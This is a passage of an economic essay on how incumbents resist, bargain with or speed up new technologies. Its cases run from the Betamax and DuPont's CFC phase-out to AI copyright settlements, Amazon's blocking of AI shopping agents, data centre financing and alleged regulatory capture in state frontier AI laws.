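Congress may have overestimated the danger of a monopoly. White-Smith's treasurer said that the piano makers had greatly exaggerated it, and complained that Aeolian never came to the hearings to defend itself. But he had his own reasons to want a right without a fixed price, and the committee had copies of some of the contracts.

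### The film studios and the video recorder

Universal and Disney sued Sony in 1976 over the Betamax, a machine that let viewers record television programmes at home. They argued that Sony was responsible for its customers' copying. An appeals court agreed in 1981 and suggested that a royalty might be a better remedy than a ban. The Supreme Court reversed the decision in January 1984 by five votes to four. It held that recording a programme to watch it later was fair use, and that Sony could sell a machine with substantial lawful uses. The studios had also asked Congress for a royalty on recorders and blank tapes, but did not get one.

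Film studios earned a great deal from the video recorder by selling films to its owners. Twentieth Century-Fox licensed 50 films to a small cassette company in 1977, and Universal and Disney were selling cassettes while their lawsuit over the recorder was still in the courts. By the late 1980s Americans were spending more on renting and buying videos than on cinema tickets, and by the mid-2000s more than twice as much, though shops kept part of that money. Screenwriters gained much less, because their share was calculated on only a fifth of what the distributor received.

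The film studios had expected the video recorder to replace their product, but it also gave them a new way to sell it. That is the usual lesson of the case, but it does not hold for every owner. In 2001 the record labels' lawsuit shut down Napster, a service for sharing music files, but people kept sharing files by other means. American recorded-music revenue more than halved between 1999 and 2014, and recovered only after the labels had licensed streaming services. Like the studios, the labels eventually sold access, but by then free copies had replaced a large part of their sales.

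### Books

Most authors had no chance to refuse AI companies, because the companies never asked them. Three writers sued Anthropic in 2024, and in June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that it was lawful to train a chatbot on copyrighted books and to buy printed books and scan them for that purpose, but not to download millions of books from pirate sites.

That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026. The Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, about 91 per cent of which had been claimed by authors or publishers. The judge rejected objections that the sum was too small and the lawyers' fees too large, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval*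 (2026).

American courts can award between $750 and $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work. For 482,000 books, that is between about $360 million and $72 billion. Even a 3 per cent chance of the maximum would have had a higher expected cost for Anthropic than the settlement.

The settlement covers past piracy and gives Anthropic no licence for future training. It covers only books registered with the US Copyright Office in time, so many foreign and self-published authors are left out. Authors whose books Anthropic bought and scanned receive nothing beyond the price of the copy.

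The $3,000 is therefore a poor guide to what a licence is worth. If Alsup is right, a developer can buy a used copy instead, so no author can charge much more than the price of that copy. But two days after his ruling, Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same court, decided a similar case for Meta only because the authors had brought too little evidence. He thought training would often be unlawful if it flooded the market with competing books. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports dozens of such suits by authors, news outlets and other owners, so the legal rule that determines the price is still uncertain.

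Some content owners have sold licences to AI companies. In 2024 HarperCollins offered authors a deal that paid $5,000 a book for three years of use by an AI company, split equally between author and publisher. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI the same year was reportedly worth up to $250 million over five years. Newspapers have a stronger bargaining position than novelists because a developer can scan a novel once but needs new reporting every day.

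### Music generators

Universal, Sony and Warner, which own most of the recorded music sold in the United States, sued Suno and Udio in June 2024. Both start-ups sold software that turns a written request into a finished song, and the labels accused them of training it on their recordings without permission. They asked for up to $150,000 a song.

Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both Udio and Suno the following month. Udio agreed to build a new service trained on licensed music, and stopped its customers from downloading the songs they made. Suno promised to replace its models with licensed ones and to limit downloads. Under both of Warner's deals, artists can choose whether the service may use their voices and names. At the end of 2025, Universal and Sony were still suing Suno.

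These agreements cover more than price. Universal got payment for its recordings and some control over Udio's product, since songs that cannot leave Udio's website cannot compete with the labels' songs on Spotify. This is close to co-option, but without the ownership stake that the cloud companies took in AI laboratories. The labels could insist on these terms because there are only three of them and a pop music generator needs at least some of their recordings.

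Independent musicians, who had no part in these agreements, filed class actions against both start-ups in 2025. Udio's paying customers also lost the ability to publish what they made, which was why many had subscribed.

### Amazon and the shopping agents

By November 2025, Amazon had blocked the crawlers (programs that copy web pages) of Meta, Google, Perplexity and OpenAI from its website. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reports that Amazon then also blocked the agent that fetches live information when a ChatGPT user asks a question.

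Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon said the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and broke the site's terms. It won an injunction in March 2026 under federal and Californian laws against computer hacking. On appeal, Amazon called the assistant "a textbook violation" of those laws, while Perplexity said the ban was meant to stifle AI rivals, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026).

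The appeals court cancelled the injunction on 4 August. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the outcome depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the customer's machine and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions on where to click. The judges concluded that the customer accesses Amazon and that the assistant is only a tool. They also thought that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). They considered Amazon's evidence of harm weak, including its concern that the assistant might not choose the best price.

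Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that an agent might still break the hacking laws if its developer's servers communicate directly with a website, and that the court did not decide whether Amazon could sue for breach of its terms of service. Amazon took up that question on 21 September in a new complaint based on contract law. It also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted.

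Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new personal AI agent. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon compared Muse to a food delivery app, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part, and said that Muse appeared to store customers' login details. Meta said that Muse could use those details without seeing them.

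Security is a reasonable concern when software holds a customer's password, but Amazon also has advertising revenue to protect, which Herrera (2026), in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*, puts at $68.6 billion a year. An agent that goes straight to a product can bypass the advertisements. Morgan Stanley expects agents to handle 10 to 20 per cent of American online shopping by 2030. If they handled that share of Amazon's sales and skipped every advertisement, Amazon would lose roughly $7 billion to $14 billion a year in advertising revenue at today's level. Amazon's own Buy for Me feature, meanwhile, places orders on other retailers' websites for Amazon's customers.

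By late November Amazon and Meta were discussing a deal to end the block, with search results and advertising as the main issues. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had said that outside agents would have to offer a "fair exchange of value", which sounds like a request for payment. This resembles the second situation in the table, because Amazon can keep some agents out and will want at least enough to replace the advertising income it expects to lose. Amazon's bargaining position is weaker because customers can send the agent to another shop. Etsy and Walmart had agreed in 2025 to let people buy their goods through ChatGPT.

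More than 10 million people had set up Muse by October, so Meta has customers to offer Amazon in return. Perplexity had a favourable court ruling but was still in litigation. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the judges left the ruling in place in September. A start-up with a new shopping agent and few users would have less to offer than either company.

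### Whether licence fees favour the richest developers

Aeolian's contracts show how a large company can gain from a rule that makes everyone pay. They would have done harm because they were exclusive, so a rival could not have bought the music at any price. Most of the known AI licences for text are not exclusive, so a second developer can buy the same articles if it has the money.

The cost of using books could be a serious obstacle, depending on what the courts decide. Buying and scanning the 482,000 books in the Anthropic settlement would cost about $10 million, assuming $20 per book. Licensing them for three years at HarperCollins's rate would cost about $2.4 billion, which only a handful of companies could afford, whereas a well-funded start-up could afford to buy and scan them. Anthropic raised $13 billion in the month it agreed to the settlement.

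Computing costs already keep small developers out of frontier AI, so licence fees probably matter more to competition where models are cheaper to train, as in music or legal research. Legal fees can also reduce competition, and Ross closed four years before any judge ruled on its copying.

How owners charge also matters, because a flat fee weighs more heavily on small developers. A fee of $100 million is 1 per cent of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion, and all of it for one that earns $100 million. A royalty on each sale, like the 2 cents on each roll, takes the same share from both. Such a royalty would be hard to apply to AI, because one answer may draw on millions of works and there is no unit like the roll to count. Legislators could charge a percentage of revenue instead, but developers that give their models away would owe nothing, and somebody would have to divide the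 money among the owners. Legislators would also have to keep the rate up to date, which Congress failed to do with the 2-cent royalty for almost seventy years.

### Who opposes data centres

AI also needs electricity and land, and the owners of these scarce inputs are often eager to sell. American electricity companies generally earn a regulated return on what they build, so they can earn more by building for large new customers. Their disputes with data centres are mostly about terms. In July 2025 Ohio's regulators approved a rule that makes large new data centres pay for at least 85 per cent of the electricity they say they will need, for up to 12 years, whether or not they use it. A utility had asked for the rule so that other customers would not have to pay for unused power lines, and the large technology companies had opposed it.

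Utilities resist when a data centre would bypass them. When Amazon wanted to take more power directly from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, two utilities objected, arguing that other customers could pay up to $140 million a year more for the grid. The utilities stood to protect their own income as well as their customers. The federal regulator rejected the arrangement in November 2024.

Other electricity users have reason to object to data centres, because they compete for the same supply. The independent monitor of PJM, the largest American grid, estimated that data centres accounted for about $9.3 billion of the cost of securing enough generating capacity for one year. Households and factories across the region share that cost.

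Most of the organised opposition to data centres comes from residents, who worry about noise, water, farmland and their bills. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks these disputes, counted 142 local groups in 24 states and estimated that opposition had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. Of the elected officials it found opposing projects, 55 per cent were Republicans and 45 per cent Democrats. Few of these opponents earn anything from an older technology that AI would replace, and they have to take their objections to a public body.

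A publisher that turns down a developer may face the same competition anyway, but a town that turns down a data centre avoids most of the noise and demand for water even if the centre is built elsewhere. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against bringing a large data centre project into the city, after residents objected to its use of water and electricity. The developer continued with the project outside the city, without the city's water.

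## Incumbents that speed a technology up

Electricity companies profit from building for data centres, so they want the centres built soon. Other incumbents may favour speed because they own the product that will replace their old one, expect a rival to launch first, or have been paid for their losses. Fear of a rival explains much pre-emptive investment, and governments that fear a foreign power behave similarly. An opponent can become a supporter if it owns the replacement, as an American chemical company did, or is compensated, as English landowners were.

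### DuPont and the ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. DuPont sold them as Freon, and in the mid-1970s had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects the Earth from ultraviolet light. Chlorine is a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

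According to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997), DuPont first urged Congress to wait two or three years for the results of research that the industry had funded with $3 million to $5 million. It warned that CFC-related industries employed more than 200,000 Americans. It also promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

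In 1975 the household products company Johnson Wax stopped using CFCs in its sprays, and many other companies did the same before the government restricted most of the remaining CFC sprays. American producers were left with too many factories, and the real price of CFCs stayed flat for more than a decade. DuPont's scientists had identified substitutes by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive. In the early 1980s the National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of ozone loss to between 2 and 4 per cent, and DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes.

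In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year, two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reviewed the evidence and found that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every case they modelled. That September, DuPont publicly supported international limits on CFCs. Customers were unlikely to design new refrigerators around a chemical whose supply governments had limited, so even a cap on production was likely to increase demand for substitutes.

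Forecasts put the price of those substitutes at five to ten times that of the two main CFCs. Suppose DuPont sells 100 units of CFCs at a price of 1 and makes 0.05 on each, for a profit of 5. A substitute costs 4 to make and sells for 5. DuPont would sell only 40 units of it, because other customers would recycle or change their methods, but its profit would be 40. Nobody will pay 5 while another producer still sells CFCs at 1, so DuPont can earn the 40 only if a rule binds its competitors, including those abroad. The regulatory cost here falls on the old product, not on the new one as in Comin and Hobijn's lobbying model.

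The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required a 50 per cent cut in CFC production by 2000. DuPont supported it only with assurances that European producers would gain no advantage. Buyers had little reason to fight the higher prices, since CFCs made up a small part of the cost of a refrigerator.

DuPont still refused to stop making CFCs altogether. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told American senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts, according to *Du Pont*, a hostile account by the environmental group Greenpeace. Later that month a scientific panel reported that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent. Three weeks after Heckert's statement, DuPont announced that it would end production as substitutes became available, according to the chronology in *Additional Dates of Interest*.

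### Science or profit

DuPont said that science alone drove the decision, and one of its managers testified that nobody discussed its financial effect in the week the company made it. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the company had already settled its commercial strategy in 1986. Both accounts could be true, because managers who expected to profit from substitutes had little reason to resist the new evidence.

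The scientific explanation best fits the timing of the 1988 announcement. The evidence changed in those three weeks while DuPont's finances did not, and McFarland had served on the panel. Profit was also not assured. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* called the decision the start of a "high-risk race", with CFC substitutes for refrigeration at least five years away and Japanese companies also working on them.

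Profit better explains which limits DuPont would accept. It wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted ten, and it preferred a compromise treaty to a stricter American law. In January 1990 it testified that ending CFC production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, a campaign database. In 1991 its executives urged the EPA to move faster. They cited new measurements over the Arctic, but DuPont had also sped up its work on substitutes since testifying. The United States then set a deadline of the end of 1995.

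DuPont also defended hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), substitutes that damage ozone, though less than CFCs do. It planned to meet as much as 40 per cent of future demand with them. It reasonably argued that without HCFCs many users would keep CFCs for longer. Congress limited HCFCs anyway and taxed the windfall profits on CFCs. Electronics companies, which bought the most profitable CFC, switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning circuit boards. DuPont therefore gained less than it had hoped.

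The ozone hole made limits on CFCs politically possible, and the largest producer accepted them because it saw a chance to sell substitutes. Neither factor alone would probably have been enough in 1987. European producers had access to the same science but moved more slowly, and they still had a large trade in aerosol sprays to protect.

DuPont had wanted customers to switch quickly from CFCs, but only to products it could sell. The Intercept (2018) reported that Chemours, which DuPont later spun off, wanted the EPA's help to secure a "level playing field" against natural refrigerants that competed with its newest chemicals.

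### Landowners and the early railways

English landowners could stop a railway more easily than almost anyone, because a railway company needed an Act of Parliament to buy land compulsorily and landowners dominated both Houses. Hepple (1974), in *The Influence of Landowners' Attitudes on Railway Alignment in Nineteenth Century England*, found that landowners usually objected to a particular route, although in the 1820s and 1830s many also feared for their privacy, their hunting and the value of their estates.

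When surveyors planned a railway between Liverpool and Manchester in 1822, landowners incited local people to obstruct them. Parliament rejected the railway company's first bill in 1825. The company then replaced its engineer, George Stephenson, and changed the route to avoid Lord Sefton's land and cross only a few of Lord Derby's fields. Both lords still opposed the second bill, but it passed in 1826.

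The Bridgewater Canal, which carried goods between the two cities, had much more to lose. According to the Bridgewater Canal's *Competition & Conflict*, its trustees withdrew their opposition in return for 1,000 railway shares and the right to appoint three directors. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, shows that the railway's supporters had told the Commons that no subscriber would hold more than ten shares. The historian Eric Richards writes that Lord Stafford, who received the canal's income, surprised most people by putting £100,000 into the railway. The trustees still went on to oppose more than 170 other bills in Parliament, so the shares secured their consent only to this railway.

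The London and Birmingham Railway had to win over many more people. In 1832 a House of Lords committee rejected its bill by 19 votes to 12, citing the number of landowners who objected, before the opponents had presented their case. Lord Wharncliffe, the committee's chairman, advised the company that landowners should be "wooed and won". The company negotiated with them, and its bill passed the following year.

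The railway company had told Parliament that the land would cost £250,000, but it paid £506,500. Victorian critics saw this as extortion. Hepple disagrees, because the whole railway cost almost twice its estimate and land made up only about 11 per cent of the total. Stephenson had originally allowed between £413,000 and £481,000 for land. On those figures, between 5 and 18 per cent of the payment may have bought consent, though his allowance may already have been somewhat generous.

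Other bargains were more blatant. The Newcastle and Carlisle Railway paid £3,000 for seven acres belonging to a landowner who had called the line an eyesore, and he dropped his opposition. In 1839 the secretary of the London and Southampton Railway confirmed to a parliamentary committee that the company had paid some landowners large sums because they could stop its bill.

By then other landowners were buying shares. Hepple lists 34 who put £94,300 into the Midland Counties Railway in 1836, including Lord Melbourne, the prime minister. Several had coal or iron to send by train, so they would gain even if the shares paid poorly.

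In the 1850s and 1860s some landowners promoted railway lines themselves. The Earl of Leicester subscribed £10,000 and his neighbours £30,000 to a line to Wells in Norfolk that needed £70,000. Sir Walter Trevelyan put £30,000 into the Wansbeck Railway in Northumberland. A witness told the House of Lords in 1863 that he expected his return from better transport for his land, not from dividends. The next year Parliament made it easier for owners of entailed estates, which they could not freely sell or mortgage, to borrow against them to invest in railways.

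Payments partly explain this change of heart, but experience probably mattered more. Once trains were running, landowners could see that a station raised the value of nearby farms. Payments for land alone would not have led them to invest. But in the early 1850s the South Eastern Railway complained that landowners in East Kent demanded a line but neither bought shares nor offered their land at farm prices.

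### Why losers rarely get paid

The landowners got their money because they bargained before Parliament voted, while they could still help to defeat the bill. Afterwards the law required the company to pay for the land it took, and from 1845 an arbitrator could settle disputed claims. Most people who lose from a new technology have neither this bargaining power nor a legal right to compensation.

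In the first example, the machine would cut the ten workshops' income from 100 a year to 60 and save their customers 70. Suppose the workshops can buy a barrier for 25 a year that is certain to keep the machine out, and the customers promise them 30 a year not to buy it. The workshops first decide whether to buy the barrier. If they let the machine in, the customers then decide whether to pay the 30.

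| What happens | Workshops get, per year | Customers gain, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Workshops buy the barrier | 75 | 0 |
| Machine arrives and customers pay | 90 | 40 |
| Machine arrives and customers do not pay | 60 | 70 |

Both sides would be better off if the customers paid the workshop owners than if the owners bought the barrier. But once the machine has spread and the workshops have closed, the owners cannot bring the barrier back, so the customers gain 30 by breaking their promise to pay. The owners foresee this and buy the barrier, and the two sides together get 75 a year instead of 130.

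Comin and Hobijn saw this difficulty between old and new producers, and Acemoglu and Robinson between rulers and their citizens.

If the customers made a single payment in advance, the workshops would not have to trust them to keep paying. The workshops need an extra 15 a year to prefer the machine to the barrier, and at 5 per cent interest a permanent income of 15 is worth 300. However, the workshops could take the 300 and still lobby for the barrier, so the customers would need something in return that the workshops could not take back.

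Shares solve part of the problem because they pay out whenever the new business makes a profit, whatever the customers later decide. The canal's railway shares worked this way, and the three directors could watch over the investment. The Pacific dockers' safeguard was that their union could still close the ports if employers stopped paying into the fund.

AI could weaken that second safeguard. Workers it has replaced cannot strike to enforce an employer's promise of retraining or a pension. They can still vote, so a promise of public benefits is safer than a company's promise, though a later government could cut the benefits. Workers therefore have the most power to bargain for compensation before AI can do their jobs, when the loss is hardest to prove.

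### Borrowing to build AI

The largest technology companies are the main funders of AI, even though it threatens some of their advertising income. Early in 2026, Amazon planned to spend about $200 billion on capital projects that year. Google's parent, Alphabet, planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Much of the money was for AI data centres.

They used to pay for most of this from profits, but now also borrow heavily. The Bank of England expects the hyperscalers, which run the largest data centres, to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is more than twice the 2025 figure and about 8 per cent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

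The Bank of England puts the debts and other commitments of the hyperscalers (Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX) at more than $4 trillion (Faisal, 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*). The total, which is not a forecast of losses, includes leases, purchase agreements and guarantees that do not appear as debt in the companies' accounts.

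The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026 describes this financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system has become more likely to spread to others. In one circular deal, in November 2025, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy computing power that runs on Nvidia's chips. If Anthropic's sales disappointed, Nvidia could lose both a customer and part of its investment.

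### How sunk investment creates haste

Suppose a company plans to spend 100 on a data centre whose chips will be useful for five years. It expects to earn 30 a year after running costs, or 150 in all, for a profit of 50. A new rule then delays sales by two years.

If the company learns of the rule before it builds, it can postpone the project. At 5 per cent interest, receiving the profit of 50 two years later costs it about 5. If it has already built the centre, the chips age while it waits, so it earns 90 instead of 150 and loses 10 on the project. The rule then costs the company 60, which gives it twelve times as much reason to oppose the rule.

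The centre's lenders have less reason to hurry. If they lent 60 of the 100, they get it all back, ignoring interest, unless the delay exceeds three years. If they lent 90, they could lose money after a delay of just over two years. The more a company relies on debt, the sooner its lenders also have reason to want quick sales.

Chip makers and builders have usually been paid by the time a data centre opens, so they care more about the next order than about how quickly the last data centre makes sales. The philosopher Herbert Spencer made a similar complaint about railways in 1854, arguing that lawyers, engineers and contractors promoted unprofitable branch lines for the sake of the work and then sold them to larger companies. A chip maker that also owns part of its customer, or a builder that keeps the data centre and rents it out, has a longer-lasting stake in how fast AI spreads.

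This reasoning shows only a motive, and the Bank's warning concerns financial stability, not lobbying. Companies also have reasons to be careful, since a faulty product can drive away customers and lead to lawsuits. Researchers could test for the effect by comparing companies that fund data centres from their own cash with those that borrow. If debt makes companies hurry, the borrowers should release products sooner and lobby harder against rules that would delay sales.

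### What a fall in share prices would change

Investors can change their minds quickly. Morningstar reports that companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week of November 2026, though prices then partly recovered. The Bank thinks the hyperscalers' commitments could come under strain if expectations of AI revenue fell. Investors who lost money on AI shares might also sell government bonds, which would make government borrowing more expensive. Governments therefore have their own reason to want the boom to continue.

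A lasting fall would make it harder to raise money for new data centres, and chip makers and builders would lose orders first. It would probably slow the training of more capable models, which needs ever more computing power. Existing data centres would remain. If the owner in the example went bankrupt and sold its new centre for 40, the buyer could recover that sum over five years by earning 8 a year, where the first owner needed 20. The buyer could then rent out computing power much more cheaply, so existing models might spread faster while progress on new ones slowed.

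If AI's financiers pulled back, the pressure for faster adoption would have to come from customers that save money by using it, such as hospitals that want AI to read their scans. Britain's railways are a partial precedent. After the speculative boom of the 1840s, shareholders pressed the large railway companies to stop extending their networks, and companies abandoned some lines that Parliament had authorised. Landowners and towns then promoted local lines because they expected to gain from the service as well as the shares.

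## When the builders of the new technology become the entrenched interest

OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, but both now lobby governments much as railways and dairy farmers once did. Unlike the newcomer in Comin and Hobijn's model, they can take part in the bargaining. They also have investors to repay and a lead over smaller developers to protect.

Critics accuse AI companies of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends its rules or regulators away from the public interest. Some say the companies want strict rules that would keep smaller rivals out, while others say they want to weaken or remove rules that would cost them money. OpenAI has faced both accusations. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license developers above a certain scale. In March 2025 the company asked the White House for relief from the hundreds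 of AI bills then before state legislatures.

### Regulation as a purchase

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" it governs. Firms want the state's help because only the state can tax people, forbid them to trade or fix a price. Stigler listed four favours an industry might seek: a subsidy, control over new entrants, restrictions on substitutes, and fixed prices. In return, the industry offers votes and campaign money. Voters seldom object, for the reasons Olson gave. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let in a new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

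Stigler's statistical test concerned lorries, a new technology that was taking freight from the railways in the early 1930s. American states limited how much a lorry could weigh, and farmers who owned lorries wanted high limits. Railways had the most to fear where they carried goods only short distances, because lorries competed best there. As Stigler expected, states with more farm lorries and longer rail journeys allowed heavier lorries. States with better roads did too, which would also have been sound engineering advice.

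Texas and Louisiana were more plainly protecting the railways. They limited a lorry to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railway stations, but allowed 14,000 if it served only one and so did not compete with the trains. The number of stations a lorry serves has no bearing on the damage it does to the road.

Later events fit the theory less well. Sam Peltzman revised it in 1976, arguing that a politician who needs customers' votes as well as producers' money will give the industry only part of what it wants. Two years later Congress began to end the board's control of air fares and routes, although most large airlines opposed the change.

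### Sincere campaigners and quiet beneficiaries

An industry can also win a rule that it could not ask for openly. The economist Bruce Yandle explained how in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists support laws that close liquor shops on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, gain because the law shuts their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers have money to spend on getting it passed, even if the two groups never meet.

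American clean-air law is a similar case. New power stations could at first meet the sulphur limit by burning cleaner coal from the West. In 1977 Congress required new ones to remove a percentage of the sulphur whatever coal they burned. This pleased many environmentalists and protected eastern mines that produced high-sulphur coal.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's idea to AI in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists are people who sincerely fear a catastrophe, and his bootleggers are the heads of AI companies who would profit if government licences kept out start-ups and free models. Andreessen also has an interest, since his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in start-ups.

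Yandle's idea helps identify who gains from a rule, but not whether the rule is good. DuPont expected to profit from the ozone treaty, but the ozone hole was real. Closing liquor shops on Sundays may prevent some accidents, even if bootleggers profit from it.

### What counts as proof

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), thought that people diagnosed capture far too readily, often on no better evidence than that an industry liked a rule. They asked accusers to do three things:

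1. Set out what the public interest required, in a form that others can dispute.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry acted to bring about the move, intended it, and had enough influence to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguished Stigler's kind of capture, in which an industry uses rules to keep rivals out, from what they called corrosive capture, in which firms make regulation weaker than the legislature intended or than would serve the public interest. North Carolina's dental board, which told teeth-whitening kiosks to stop, is an example of the first kind. Capture also varies in degree: it is strong if the public would be better off without the rule, and weak if the rule still does more good than harm. Repeal solves strong capture, but repealing a weakly captured rule would complete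 the industry's effort to weaken it.

### Do the state laws keep small developers out?

Three large American states have passed laws aimed at frontier AI. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | In force | Who bears the main duties | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, respect protections for whistleblowers |
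| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, and from 2028 an independent audit every year |

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said hurt start-ups. Anthropic had endorsed California's AI safety bill, SB 53, a month earlier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the law exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

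The exemption largely answers the accusation. The cost of complying with a law, like a flat licence fee, burdens small companies most, but the exemption spares them that cost. The law could still favour Anthropic slightly over rivals of its own size, because the company already had a public safety policy from 2023 and so had less to change. But that advantage would not keep newcomers out, so the accusation fails at Carpenter and Moss's second step.

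The licensing agency Altman proposed, which Congress never created, would have been a more plausible barrier because developers would have needed its permission before training a large model.

The revenue threshold has a different weakness: a developer's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory started by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without selling a product. A foreign developer that gives its models away may also earn little. An exemption that protects competition therefore also exempts some developers whose models could be as capable as those the law covers.

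### How the state laws became milder

There is more evidence for the second accusation. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down and to hire an outside auditor every year. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic judged that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Newsom vetoed it, saying that it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them, and that it might give the public false confidence. The next year Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, introduced SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure.

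New York also weakened its bill before it became law. The version both houses passed in June 2025 set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology trade groups lobbied against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law drops the ban and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million.

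A bill passed by both houses is reasonable evidence of what the legislature intended, so New York meets the second part of the test. It probably meets much of the third, since the industry asked for a weaker law and got one. But Hochul also brought the law close to California's, and companies that operate in both states can reasonably argue for similar rules. The incident deadline remained much shorter than California's, so if this was capture, it was weak capture.

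Illinois is evidence to the contrary. It adopted an audit requirement like the one California lost with the veto of SB 1047, after the industry had spent two years arguing for weaker rules.

### Fifty state laws or one national law

The AI companies' most ambitious request is federal preemption, a national law that overrides state laws on the same matter. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Supporters then tried and failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill. NOTUS, a Washington news site, attributes both defeats to bipartisan opposition. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and in 2026 he urged Congress to override them.

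According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), the industry argues that fifty different sets of rules would slow development and give China an advantage. The claim about slower development has some force, especially for small companies. If obeying each state's law costs $200,000, obeying fifty costs $10 million, which a large company would barely notice but a start-up might not survive. A patchwork of laws can therefore be a barrier to entry. However, start-ups are mostly exempt from the frontier laws that the companies complain about. The argument applies better to other state rules, such as those on chatbots or automated hiring, which may cover firms of any size.

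Critics object mainly to removing state rules before Congress has written any to replace them, and the test for corrosive capture depends on that point. A national law with duties as strong as New York's would override the states without weakening anyone's protection, whereas a bare ban on state laws would be a clear case of corrosive capture. Companies have asked for preemption in writing, which documents both action and intent. But by the November 2026 election Congress had rejected the idea twice and enacted nothing, so the record shows a determined attempt without the required shift in policy.

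Pressure also came from the government, which complicates any claim that the industry caused it. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the White House pressed a Utah legislator to drop an AI transparency bill. He later won his primary.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had criticised the ten-year ban on state laws, which Amodei called "far too blunt an instrument". In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would not have required the outside evaluators who test models to have a licence. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic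 called "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite.

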